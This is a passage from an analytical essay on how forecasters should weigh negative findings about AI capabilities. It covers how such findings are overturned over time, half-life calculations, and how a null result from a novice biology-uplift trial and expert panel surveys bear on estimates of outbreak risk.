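| Models fail to list the moves for a tall Tower of Hanoi (June 2025) | Models write programs that solve 15 disks (June 2025) | Under 1 | Mistaken, if a program counts as a solution |
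| The same finding, read as a limit on long procedures | A voting system completes 20 disks (November 2025) | 5 | Claim of impossibility false |
| AI slows expert programmers by 19% (July 2025) | Estimated speedups of 18% and 4%, neither significant (February 2026) | 7 | Probably overtaken |
| None of 16 models solves an algebra problem (August 2025) | None of 31 models solves it consistently (2026) | About 11 | Held in a weaker form |
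| Leading systems score 0.26% on ARC-AGI-3 (early 2026) | GPT-6 Astra scores 99.9% with the better harness (late 2026) | Under 9 | Overtaken |
| Leading models sometimes fail very easy questions (mid-2026) | The best five rarely fail once but often fail to be perfect (November 2026) | About 5 | Held in a weaker form |

Eight of the ten rows are reversals of some sort, but that share is not a reliable estimate of the base rate, because people remember a failure when something dramatic happens to it, and few write an article to report that a model still can't do something. If 30 of 100 negative findings were overturned within a year, and commentators mentioned 80% of those but only 10% of the 70 that stood, a reader would hear of 24 overturned findings and seven that stood, and would conclude that 77% of findings are overturned.

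The speed of the reversals in the table is misleading for a related reason. The five findings that newer systems overtook, or probably overtook, lasted a median of about seven months, but a list compiled soon after the findings can only include reversals that have already happened. If the true half-life of findings were one year, those overturned within their first year would have lasted a median of 5.0 months. If it were two years, the median would be 5.5 months. These medians are so close that the typical age at which findings on such a list were overturned is almost useless for estimating how long findings last in general.

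One way to measure the base rate is to list every negative finding from a given month before anyone knows whether it held up, then repeat each test on new models after six, 12 and 24 months. But researchers rarely repeat their tests. Only three of the 40 studies that Iacono audited had clearly rerun anything on a successor model. A finding may therefore appear to have held up only because nobody has retested it.

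### Findings that have held

The algebra problem is the best example of a finding that survived a determined attempt to revise it. Frieder and Hart gave each of their 16 models one attempt, so the original evidence was weaker than the title suggests. If each model had a 10% chance of solving the problem, there would still be a 19% chance that all 16 failed. Frieder and Hart expected developers to fix this failure soon. *No LLM Aced Yu Tsumura's 554th Problem*, a new version of the work published in 2026, covered 31 models from 2025 and 2026. It weakened the claim from "cannot be readily solved" to "cannot be stably solved", which suggests that some models now succeed some of the time.

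Even this case is weak evidence about AI's mathematical ability, because the problem came from a search through more than 300 group theory problems, few of which produced such consistent failures, and a large enough search will find a problem that suits the argument. By December 2026 AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, so a forecaster who had used the algebra problem to judge the limits of AI in mathematics would have been badly wrong, even though the finding itself largely held.

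The failures in *Humanity's First Exam* are also selected, but their pattern may help predict which ones will last. A model that was right 97% of the time and made errors at random would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The best five models did so 85.8% of the time on average, so their errors must be concentrated in certain questions. Across all 18 models Kelly and colleagues tested, 73% of the wrong answers were on questions about visual perception, where longer reasoning helped much less than it did with text.

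*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey of this literature, separates fundamental failures, which appear across many tasks and usually come from how language models are built, from limitations in particular fields. If the distinction is sound, fundamental failures should last longer. The distinction would be more useful if somebody had sorted the failures in advance and then checked which ones disappeared, because a failure can seem fundamental at first, as the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi did to many people in June 2025.

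Other negative findings are too new to count as either upheld or overturned. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tested six current models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) gave an early answer of no. Neither finding has been overturned, but nearly every finding in the table also still stood when it was a few weeks old.

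### Null results in other sciences

Researchers in other fields have repeated null results more systematically. One of the replication projects that Pawel and colleagues criticized repeated experiments from influential cancer biology papers. It counted 80% of the original null results as replicated, compared with 40% of the positive ones. This is weak evidence that null results hold up better, because the project included only 15 of them and small samples make its standard for replicating a null result easy to meet.

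Medicine has a larger record of reversals, though mostly of positive findings. In *A Decade of Reversal* (2013), Prasad and colleagues reviewed ten years of the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found 363 articles that tested an established medical practice. In 146 of them (40%), the practice proved no better than what it had replaced, or worse, while 138 (38%) confirmed it. Doctors had believed that these treatments worked, so the 40% figure is a reason for caution about positive findings. The trials of clot-dissolving drugs are closer to a mistaken null result about AI, because most of those trials failed to detect a real benefit.

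Neither record can show how often newer systems overtake a negative finding. A drug that does nothing for a disease in 2015 will do nothing for it in 2025, because it is the same drug, so a null result in those fields can be overturned only if it was wrong. The products called "ChatGPT" and "Claude" change every few months, so a forecaster who uses the 80% survival rate for null results in cancer biology still has to add a separate allowance for new models.

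### Turning a half-life into a monthly rate

In the absence of a measured rate, a forecaster can assume a half-life, which is the time it takes for newer systems to overtake half of all sound negative findings. If the half-life is *H* months and the rate is constant, the chance that a newer system overtakes a finding within *t* months is:

1 − 2^(−*t*/*H*)

Setting *t* to 1 gives the monthly rate. The common shortcut of dividing 50% by the number of months in the half-life understates it. For a half-life of 12 months, the shortcut gives 4.2% a month, and at that rate only 40% of findings would be overturned in a year.

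| Assumed half-life | Monthly rate | Overtaken within 6 months | Within 12 months | Within 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 10.9% | 50% | 75% | 94% |
| 12 months | 5.6% | 29% | 50% | 75% |
| 24 months | 2.8% | 16% | 29% | 50% |

Every number in this table depends on an assumed half-life, and no study supports one row over another, but the table shows how much the assumption matters. The biology trial ended in August 2025, about 28 months before the start of 2028. Half-lives of six, 12 and 24 months give a 96%, 80% and 55% chance that a newer system gains the missing capability by then. The invented example near the start also used 80%. In that example, a null result had lowered the probability that current AI had the capability to 33%. The probability that some AI has it by 2028 would then be 97%, 87% or 70%, depending on the half-life. Most arguments about a trial's statistics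 would change the forecast by less than that.

A negative finding's age runs from the date researchers tested the system, not the date they published. The biology trial's results came out six months after testing. With a half-life of 12 months, there was already a 29% chance that newer models had overtaken them. A finding's age resets to zero only if somebody repeats the test with current models and they fail too.

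A constant rate is also a simplification. Suppose that half of all findings have a half-life of six months and the other half are never overturned. Newer systems would overturn 38% of all findings in the first year but only another 9% in the second. A finding that has survived several serious retests is then probably in the durable half, and the forecaster should give it a lower monthly chance of being overturned. Faster progress in AI would raise that chance.

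For some tasks, a forecaster can replace the general half-life with a measured trend. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, track the time horizon of AI models, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. On METR's largely software-based tasks, the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. If a model fails at a task eight times as long as its horizon, a newer model would be able to complete it half the time after three doublings, or about 11 months. A task 64 times as long would take six doublings, or about 22 months. These estimates assume that the trend continues, that a success rate of one half is good enough, and that the task is difficult mainly because it is long. The last assumption is reasonable for many programming jobs but not for growing cells in a laboratory.

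## From a capability estimate to a risk estimate

The harm in a risk forecast can usually happen whether or not AI has the capability that a study tested. The risk estimate is therefore an average of two risks, weighted by how likely each situation is:

risk = P(capability) × risk with it + P(no capability) × risk without it

Parry and colleagues surveyed a panel about the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The median estimate was 0.7% if a repeat of the biology trial found a fivefold benefit from AI, and 0.3% if it found none. A forecaster who thinks it 50% likely that AI gives such a benefit starts halfway between these estimates, at 0.50%.

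The trial's counts gave a likelihood ratio of 0.03 for a fivefold increase in the odds of success. Taken at face value, that lowers the probability of the capability from 50% to 3% and the risk from 0.50% to 0.31%. A forecaster who thinks there is a 40% chance that poor elicitation hid the effect would instead use a ratio of 0.42, which lowers the probability of the capability to 30% and the risk to 0.42%. Here the odds of the capability fall by 58%, its probability by 41% and the risk by only 16%.

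### The floor under the estimate

A finding that AI lacks the capability cannot by itself lower the estimate below 0.3%. That figure covers the risk of an outbreak without this kind of help, including from laboratory accidents, which are human-caused under the survey's definition. A forecaster who drops to 0.1% after such a finding must also have changed their mind about something else, such as how often laboratories have accidents.

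How far the risk estimate can fall depends on the ratio of the risk with the AI capability to the risk without it, and published estimates of that ratio differ. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimated the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker or very small group at 0.15% without advanced AI help and 1.0% if AI enabled many more science graduates to make a virus and also helped with planning. The median estimates from eleven reviewers were 0.1% and 0.6%.

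Safeguards narrow the gap. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert in an earlier survey put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With protections on the models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material, the estimate was 0.4%. The table applies the ratio of 0.42 to each pair for a forecaster who starts at 50%, and assumes that safeguards leave the 0.3% unchanged.

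| Source of the two risks | Without the capability | With it | Before the null | After the null | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parry and colleagues | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.50% | 0.42% | 16% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 0.3% | 1.25% | 0.78% | 0.58% | 25% |
| The same experts, with safeguards | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.35% | 0.33% | 6% |
| Righetti | 0.15% | 1.0% | 0.58% | 0.40% | 30% |
| Righetti's reviewers | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.35% | 0.25% | 29% |

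The rows define the capability differently, so a forecaster shouldn't apply one row's likelihood ratio to another without checking that it fits. For example, Righetti's higher figure applies only if AI helps with both laboratory work and planning, but the biology trial tested only laboratory work.

The risks with and without AI help are both very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the risk without AI help runs from 0.02% to 1.4%, a seventyfold spread, so two people can agree completely about a null result and still publish very different forecasts. But if they also agree on the ratio between the two risks, they will cut their forecasts by similar proportions.

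### The effect of the forecast date

To allow for newer systems, suppose that if current AI lacks the capability, there is a 50% chance that a later system acquires it by the forecast date:

P(capability by the date) = P(now) + P(not now) × 50%

| | Capability now | Risk if no newer system arrives | Risk with a 50% chance of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the finding | 50% | 0.50% | 0.60% |
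| After a ratio of 0.42 | 30% | 0.42% | 0.56% |
| After a ratio of 0.03 | 3% | 0.31% | 0.51% |
| Capability certainly absent now | 0% | 0.30% | 0.50% |

The stronger finding lowers the risk estimate by 38% if the forecaster ignores newer systems, but by only 16% if the forecaster accounts for them. Even proof that current AI lacks the capability would then lower the estimate only to 0.50%, rather than 0.30%, because there would still be a 50% chance that a later system will have it.

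The change in risk is the product of three numbers: the change in the probability that AI has the capability now, the chance that no newer system would have supplied it anyway, and the difference between the risk with the capability and the risk without it. For the weaker finding, that is about 20 percentage points × 0.5 × 0.4 percentage points, or 0.04 percentage points. If any of these numbers is close to zero, the finding barely changes the forecast, however good the study was.

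Forecasters can easily underestimate the chance that a capability will arrive by a given date. Most participants in the earlier survey thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. But a capability that arrives in December 2028 can hardly cause an outbreak in 2028, since an attacker would need time to use it. The forecaster should therefore estimate the chance that the capability arrives at least some months before the forecast period ends.

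### What a failure implies about the speed of progress

The 50% chance of arrival may need to change after a failure. The traditional way to estimate the chance of something that hasn't happened yet is the rule of succession, devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. After *n* failures and no successes, it puts the chance that the next attempt succeeds at 1/(*n* + 2), as if the observer had seen one success and one failure before starting to count.

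Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied the rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost. Counting each year from 1956, when AI research began, as a failed attempt gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the year after 2020 and about a 20% chance by 2036. But the same rule implies that in 1956 there was a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson rejected this as far too optimistic, because ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. The result also depends on the arbitrary choice of time unit, since counting months instead of years raises the 91% to 99%.

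Davidson's semi-informative priors generalize the rule. The forecaster chooses a starting probability, 1/*N*, by looking at how long similar projects took, and a number of "virtual successes", *v*, which controls how slowly the estimate responds to failure. The forecaster also decides when to start counting and what counts as a trial. After *n* failed trials, the chance of success on the next one is:

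1 / (*N* + *n*/*v*)

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives an example with a starting probability of 1/100. After 100 failures, the estimate falls to 1/200 if the prior includes one virtual success, but only to 1/110 if it includes ten.

Davidson's central starting probability for AGI was 1/300 a year. With one virtual success, 64 years of failure lower it by 18%, to 1/364, which gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson concluded that the failure to build AGI so far was not strong evidence against building it soon. Someone with a much lower forecast must have expected, before the project began, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

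A forecaster can apply the formula to a missing capability by treating each new generation of leading models as a trial. Suppose the next generation has a one-in-five chance of gaining the capability, *v* is 1, and four generations will appear before the forecast date. The chance that at least one of the four gains it is 50%, allowing for what the forecaster would learn from each failure. One additional failure lowers the chance for the next generation to one in six and the chance over four generations to 44%. This lowers the risk after the finding with a ratio of 0.03 from 0.51% to 0.48%. With ten virtual successes (*v* = 10), the additional failure would lower the chance over four generations only from 58% to 57%.

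A forecaster can easily count the same failure twice here. The 50% is the chance that the capability arrives if current AI lacks it, so it should already account for the current generation's failure. The forecaster should lower it only if they didn't consider that failure when setting it, or if the study shows more than a failure, for instance that the models came nowhere near success.

Retests avoid this problem. If the next generation also fails, three remain and the chance of arrival drops from 50% to 38%. About seven percentage points of the drop come from the lost time, and the other five come from the forecaster giving each remaining generation a lower chance of success.

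The forecast also depends on what counts as a trial. When Davidson counted growth in computing power instead of years, the central estimate for AGI by 2036 rose from 4% to 15%, because computing power was growing so fast that many more trials would fit into the years ahead. A failure is weak evidence about the future when developers are about to devote far more resources to the problem than they have so far.

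The main weakness of this method is that it counts a model that fails at the last step of a task the same as one that fails at the first. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, treats the framework as more useful for checking forecasts built from the details of AI progress, since those forecasts may share the same errors, than for its particular dates. The framework can also provide a check after a null result, because a forecaster who halves the expected rate of progress after one failure is implying that they knew very little about that rate beforehand.

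### Novices, experts and other routes to harm

The biology trial tested people with almost no laboratory experience, but someone with a lot of experience could also start an outbreak. Some critics of novice trials argue that AI's help for experts matters more and comes earlier. Experts know what to ask, recognize wrong answers and often have only one or two gaps in their knowledge, so they can benefit from a model that would leave a novice stuck. Past attackers were often trained. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees, and a senior US biodefense researcher probably carried out the anthrax attacks of 2001. By the time a trial shows that AI helps novices, the critics say, experts may have had dangerous help for years.

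If they are right, a forecaster should expect a null result among novices whether or not AI already helps experts, so the result's likelihood ratio for the expert route is close to 1. Suppose that half of the extra 0.4 points of risk comes through novices and half through experts, and that the forecaster starts with a 50% probability that AI helps each group. Applying a ratio of 0.42 only to novices lowers the risk from 0.50% to 0.46%, while applying it to both groups would lower the risk to 0.42%. Even if the forecaster were certain that AI doesn't help novices, the risk would still be 0.40%.

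One reply is that there are far more novices. Righetti estimates that the people worldwide with enough money to attempt an attack include about 150,000 with a doctorate in laboratory biology, about 20 million with a bachelor's degree in science or technology, and about 200 million others. Only a tiny fraction of any group would want to cause an epidemic. But multiplying Righetti's central values suggests that, if AI gave both kinds of help, roughly two thirds of the risk would come from the people with bachelor's degrees. They are more like the trial's participants, most of whom were undergraduates, than like professional virologists.

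Results from novices also bear on the other routes. The wrong advice that the models gave novices could also mislead someone with moderate training, though an expert would catch more of the errors. If the null result has a ratio of 0.8 for the expert route instead of 1, the risk in the example ends at 0.45%.

Experts do not always gain first. Only novices have much room to improve on a task experts already do well, and AI could bring many more people up to the level experts reached without it. A null result among experts on such a task would be weak evidence about novices. No published laboratory trial seems to have tested AI help for experts, so the forecaster has to guess the ratio for the expert route, and that guess can affect the forecast more than the statistics of the novice trial.

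### Models that link test scores to harm

Some researchers build the connection between capability and harm explicitly. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a method with six steps, which they developed for cyberattacks:

1. Choose representative scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack.
2. Break each scenario down into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each stage, and the damage from a successful attack.
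3. Estimate these quantities without AI, mainly from historical rates and incident reports.
4. Choose a relevant benchmark for each quantity that AI might change.
5. Ask experts what each quantity would be if a model could solve that benchmark's tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers in a simulation that gives a range for the yearly harm.

A negative finding affects the fifth step. Experts give estimates for about five levels of difficulty, and the hardest level that a model can solve determines which estimate applies. A model counts as solving a task only if it succeeds more than nine times in ten, so one that succeeds half the time counts as failing, even though an attacker who can try repeatedly might find it very useful.

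An attack succeeds only if every stage does, so the model multiplies the stages' probabilities. If three stages succeed 90%, 80% and 10% of the time without AI, the overall chance is 7.2%. AI that made the first stage certain to succeed would raise this only to 8%, but AI that raised the last stage to 40% would raise it to 28.8%. A finding that AI can't help with the hardest stage should therefore move the forecast much more than the same finding about an easy one. Murray and colleagues don't estimate AI's effect on stages that already succeed more than 85% of the time.

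If attackers have several ways to complete a stage, a negative finding about one of them lowers the risk estimate less. With two independent methods that each work 10% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 19%. Ruling out one method lowers that chance to 10%.

The weakest step is the fifth, where experts turn a test score into the probability that a real attack gets past a given stage. Murray and colleagues rely on expert opinion there because there is little data on actual harm from AI. They match each quantity to a single benchmark, even where the skill involved is too broad for one test to cover. To check the baseline estimates from the third step, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. That result is encouraging, but it comes from one reviewer, and the check did not cover the fifth step.

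Evidence from biology suggests that risk estimates based on capability can be badly wrong. AI helped novices far more in Zhang and colleagues' computer-based study than in the laboratory trial. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks don't measure hands-on skill, or whether a novice can get useful information from a model during a long project. Experts had said that the yearly risk would rise fivefold if AI matched top virologists on the troubleshooting test, but o3 matched them a few months before the trial produced its null result.

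Errors in these models can also compound. Poor elicitation lowers a system's scores on every benchmark, and so lowers the estimates for every stage. Suppose AI would give an attacker a 60% chance of success at each of three stages, but weak elicitation lowers the estimate to 40%. The estimated chance of succeeding at all three is then 6.4%, when the true chance is 21.6%. Murray and colleagues expect that if a model included the probability of under-elicitation, it would outweigh every other quantity.

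### Predicting uplift for new models

Trials with human participants take months, and developers release new models faster than that. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose to predict the results for new models from benchmark scores. They define uplift, *U*, as people's performance with AI divided by their performance without it, and suggest fitting a regression to past trials:

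*U* ≈ *β*₁ × score₁ + *β*₂ × score₂ + … + *β*ₙ × scoreₙ

Each coefficient *β* is the change in uplift associated with a one-point rise on one benchmark. Once researchers had estimated the coefficients, they could predict a new model's uplift from its scores within hours. They would run human trials only as spot checks and on models whose predicted uplift exceeded a set limit. A forecaster could use these predictions to judge whether an old null result still applied to newer models, instead of assuming a half-life for it.

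There isn't yet enough data to fit the equation. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of AI help with harmful tasks, six of which found no significant effect. Four don't state a sample size, and only five report an uplift ratio. The tasks range from drafting attack plans to solving a cybersecurity challenge, so a difference in uplift between two studies may come from the task rather than the model. The ratio is also undefined when nobody succeeds without AI, because the calculation divides by zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a special warning that AI has made something newly possible.

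Researchers can't ethically ask participants to make a weapon, so they must use a harmless substitute task, which adds another gap between what a study measures and the risk being forecast. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest accepting a substitute if it explains more than 25% of the variation in performance on similar tasks. A substitute that barely met this standard would leave nearly three quarters of the variation unexplained.

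New models will also often score higher than any model in the data, so the regression would have to extrapolate. If uplift stays near 1 until models become reliable enough to guide a whole project and then rises quickly, a line fitted to earlier trials will underestimate the uplift from newer models. For the same reason, a null result from a high-scoring model is valuable data for the regression, but a forecaster can't tell from it alone whether high scores never lead to much uplift in the laboratory or had not yet done so in 2025.

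## How expert forecasters revised their estimates after studies

Few forecasters record a probability both before and after a study, so there is little evidence on how they revise their estimates. Most of the evidence on AI comes from the survey that Parry and colleagues ran around the biology trial. Before the results came in, they asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's outcome and the risk of a large outbreak. Three months later, they told the panel the results and asked again.

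### What the panel expected from the trial

The panel predicted what share of novices would complete all three core tasks. These are the median predictions:

| Group | Internet only | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole panel | 12% | 27% | +15 points |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 points |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | +10 points |
| Virologists and biosecurity experts together | 20% | 40% | +20 points |
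| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

Superforecasters came closest to novices' actual success rates, both with and without AI, and virologists overestimated them the most. But virologists were the least wrong about how much AI would help proportionally. The ratio of their median forecasts implies that they expected AI to multiply the success rate by 1.3, compared with 2 for the superforecasters and a little more than 2 for the whole panel.

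Neither ranking is secure with groups this small. Parry and colleagues tested four comparisons between groups, and none was statistically significant. When they redrew the sample at random many times, superforecasters gave the lowest predictions and virologists the highest in more than 75% of the draws, which leaves a fair chance that another panel would have produced a different order.

If the panel's median of 27% had been the true success rate, four or fewer of the 77 AI users would have succeeded in only about one trial in a million. At the superforecasters' 16%, the figure would still be about one in 280. The internet group's result was less surprising, because at a true rate of 12%, five or fewer of 76 people would succeed about 9% of the time.

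### How the panel revised its outbreak estimate

The outbreak question covered any human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer before the result was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread.

Of the 65 people who answered the second survey, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Only 40% lowered it, although Parry and colleagues write in their summary that most forecasters revised slightly downwards. The median estimate fell by a third, from 0.3% to 0.2%, but the median individual change was zero.

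The direction of the change is still fairly clear. If each of the 35 people who changed their estimates had been equally likely to raise or lower them, a split at least as uneven as 26 to 9 would occur less than 1% of the time.

A fall from 0.3% to 0.2% multiplies the odds by about 0.67. That figure is rough, partly because of rounding. A reported 0.3% could be anything from 0.25% to 0.35%, and a reported 0.2% anything from 0.15% to 0.25%, so the true factor could be anywhere from 0.43 to 1. But people tend to choose round numbers for small probabilities, so the medians may have been exactly 0.3% and 0.2%.

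Medians are also a poor guide to how far people moved. If five forecasters start at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 5%, and only the middle one changes, to 0.2%, the median falls by a third. If instead the top two drop to 0.5% and 1%, the median stays at 0.3%, although the average falls from 1.3% to 0.4%. The published figures don't include the average change or the size of each person's revision, so they don't show which kind of shift occurred.

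Besides the trial result, respondents saw one another's predictions, and their estimates on the second survey were noticeably closer together. Somebody who had started at 0.005% and learned that most colleagues were far higher might reasonably have raised their estimate, which could explain some of the nine increases. Three months of other news could also have influenced respondents. Separating these influences would have required a comparison group that answered both surveys without learning the trial result.

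Parry and colleagues also identified the 15 people who had best predicted the trial, based on 12 questions with known answers. Ten were superforecasters and five were biosecurity experts. Their median estimate fell from 0.18% to 0.10%, a larger proportional cut than the whole panel's, although they had less reason to be surprised. But the median of 15 estimates is a single person's answer. Six of the 15 lowered their estimates, eight left them unchanged and one raised theirs, much the same pattern as in the full group.

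### How a novice trial could cut outbreak risk by a third

The factor of 0.67 applies to the odds of an outbreak. A forecaster can reach a cut that large from evidence about AI alone only by treating the trial as strong evidence. Suppose the risk is 0.45% if AI gives novices substantial help and 0.15% if it does not. A forecaster who gives the help a 50% chance starts at 0.30%. To reach 0.20%, the forecaster has to lower that chance to 17%, which requires a likelihood ratio of 0.2. The likelihood ratio from the trial's counts was 0.16 for a tripling of the odds of success and 0.42 for a doubling, before any discount for poor elicitation or allowance for newer models.

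However, the trial also showed that novices without AI did worse than the panel had expected. That lowers the estimate of the risk that would remain even if AI were no help. Parry and colleagues report that the panel cut its forecasts of whether novices could complete a full virus-making protocol by much more than it cut the outbreak risk. A forecaster who had thought determined amateurs were a serious danger with only the internet could therefore have lowered the risk estimate by a third without reading too much into the comparison between the two groups.

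### When an unchanged estimate is reasonable

The 30 people who did not change their estimates may have had good reasons. Someone who attributes most of the risk to laboratory accidents, governments or trained scientists should barely change their estimate after a trial of novices. If such sources account for 0.27 percentage points of a 0.30% estimate, halving the rest gives 0.285%, which most people would still write as 0.3%. A forecaster might also have expected the null result, or thought that models released before 2028 would matter much more than those of mid-2025.

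In the essay for METR, Righetti says the trial directly addresses only one threat, a novice who uses AI for laboratory work, but still treats it as evidence about many others because models' scores in different fields tend to rise together. Two forecasters who disagree on that point could respond very differently to the same result without either making a mistake.

A forecaster can't consistently plan to raise the estimate after a positive result and leave it unchanged after a null. Suppose a forecaster at 0.3% would have gone to 0.7% if the trial had found a fivefold benefit. If they gave that finding a 10% chance, the other possible results have to lower the estimate to 0.26% on average. If they gave it a 25% chance, the estimate has to fall to 0.17%. The median panelist expected AI to more than double the success rate, so many panelists probably thought a large benefit quite likely. Those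 panelists would need an offsetting reason to leave their estimates unchanged, such as alarming news from elsewhere in the same three months.

### Forecasts conditional on future trials

Parry and colleagues asked the panel to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models, and to say what various results would imply for 2028. That produced several medians which are easy to confuse:

| Forecast | Median outbreak risk in 2028 |
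|---|---|
| Before the 2025 result | 0.3% |
| After the 2025 result | 0.2% |
| If a repeat finds that only 5% of participants succeed | 0.3% |
| If it finds 25% with AI and 5% without | 0.7% |
| If it finds that half the participants succeed | 1.3% |

These answers would be inconsistent if they came from one person. That person's forecast after the 2025 result should be the average of the forecasts they would make after each possible result of a repeat study. It therefore can't be lower than their forecast for a repeat in which novices did almost as badly as possible, unless even lower success rates would lower the forecast much further. The most likely explanation is that the figures are rounded medians from partly different groups. Parry and colleagues note that some of the figures describe all 77 people and others only the 65 who answered twice.

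A forecaster using the table should compare answers to the same question. Going from no uplift to a fivefold uplift multiplies the risk by 2.3, and going from 5% to 50% success multiplies it by 4.3. Dividing 0.7% by the 0.2% in the second row gives 3.5, but part of that increase comes from mixing two baselines.

These ratios show that the panel thought the trial measured some, but far from all, of what matters. The panel associated even a tenfold rise in novices' success rate with only about a fourfold rise in the risk of an outbreak.

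### The virology test that AI had already passed

An earlier survey shows that a conditional forecast may be a poor guide to what people do once the condition comes true. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters about 13 possible AI capabilities. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Their median risk estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that AI had already met this condition.

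Taken literally, the answers implied a fivefold increase in risk. But when Parry and colleagues surveyed their panel some months later, the median was again 0.3%, even though they defined the harm slightly more broadly to include economic damage.

The two panels were different people, so this doesn't prove that anyone changed an earlier answer. A conditional forecast can also overshoot for a good reason. Experts in the survey were imagining a world where AI had passed the test years earlier than they expected, which might also contain other fast-moving dangers. When o3 passed, experts could see that the rest of the world looked much as before. It is also possible, though harder to justify, that people lower their opinion of a test once AI has passed it.

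Multiplying the two surveys' answers together would also be a mistake, because the test score adds less once a forecaster has the trial's result. The test mattered mainly as a sign that AI could help people in a laboratory, and the trial examined that more directly. Raising 0.3% to 1.5% for the test and then applying the panel's factor of 0.67 for the trial gives 1.0%, five times the median the panel reached.

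The same caution applies to the 0.7% estimate for a future trial with a fivefold benefit. It usefully shows what people now think such a result would mean, but their estimate may be different once they see one.

### Forecasters usually expect effects to be too large

Forecasters also overestimated AI's benefit in METR's trial of experienced programmers, which found that AI slowed them down by 19%. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* reports predictions from 34 economics experts and 54 machine learning experts, who had received detailed information about the trial's design. On average, the economists expected AI to cut the time per task by 39% and the machine learning experts by 38%. The programmers expected a cut of 24%.

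The economists' forecasts ranged from an 80% cut in completion time to an 82% increase, so at least one economist correctly predicted a slowdown. None of the machine learning experts did, and the least optimistic expected no effect. METR had offered most of the forecasters up to $50 for accuracy. Under its payment formula, predicting a 38% cut earned about $20, while predicting no effect would have earned about $49.

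The programmers were wrong about the overall size of AI's effect, but roughly right about which tasks it would help with more or less. AI slowed them down least on the tasks where they had expected it to help most, and not at all on the third of tasks with the largest predicted speedups. The tasks they expected to take longer also tended to do so.

*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) found the same combination on a much larger scale. People overestimated treatment effects on average, but their average forecast was still quite predictive of the actual effect. The study covered 100 projects and 53,298 forecasts, with results available for 66 of the projects. Expertise in the field did not improve accuracy, which fits the virologists' poor performance, and people who were more confident in their forecasts tended to be less accurate.

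Experience doesn't seem to stop forecasters from overestimating effects. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) examined predictions about nudges, small changes meant to influence people's choices. Behavioral scientists expected text messages to raise flu vaccination by 4.5 percentage points, but the actual increase was 2.1. In a separate set of randomized trials, a model that always predicted no effect was more accurate than the scientists, and even those who had run the most trials overestimated the effects by 2.2 percentage points.

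Predicting zero is a crude remedy, and language models may offer a better one. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) had language models predict 3,068 effects from research plans whose results came out after the models' training data ended. Their forecasts were substantially more accurate than always predicting zero.

Overestimating an effect beforehand makes a null result look more dramatic than it should. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to triple novices' odds of success. The biology trial's counts cut the odds of that hypothesis, relative to no effect, by a factor of six. If the forecaster had first halved the expected effect on a logarithmic scale, to an odds ratio of about 1.7, the same counts would have cut the odds of that smaller effect by a factor of only about two. Experts could probably have avoided much of their shock at the result by lowering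 their estimates before the trial.

### Errors in the other direction

Forecasters sometimes underestimate AI progress. Epoch AI reviewed predictions for 2025 from 421 people, mostly recruited online by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Even so, their median forecasts were clearly too low for two of the five benchmarks. They expected 62% on a set of cybersecurity tasks where the best model reached 82%, and 60% on a set of computer tasks where it reached 73%. Their forecast for a coding benchmark was too high, at 88% when the actual result was 81%. They were almost exactly right about the other two, which covered difficult mathematics and machine learning research.

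Forecasters gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and similar risks from "medium" to "high", and OpenAI did raise it. Epoch AI considers the forecast an underestimate and links it to forecasters' doubts that AI could meaningfully help non-experts. One case is weak evidence of bias, since events with a 30% chance should happen three times in ten. The rating is also a company's judgement of its own model, and the company can raise it without any trial in which novices do better with AI help.

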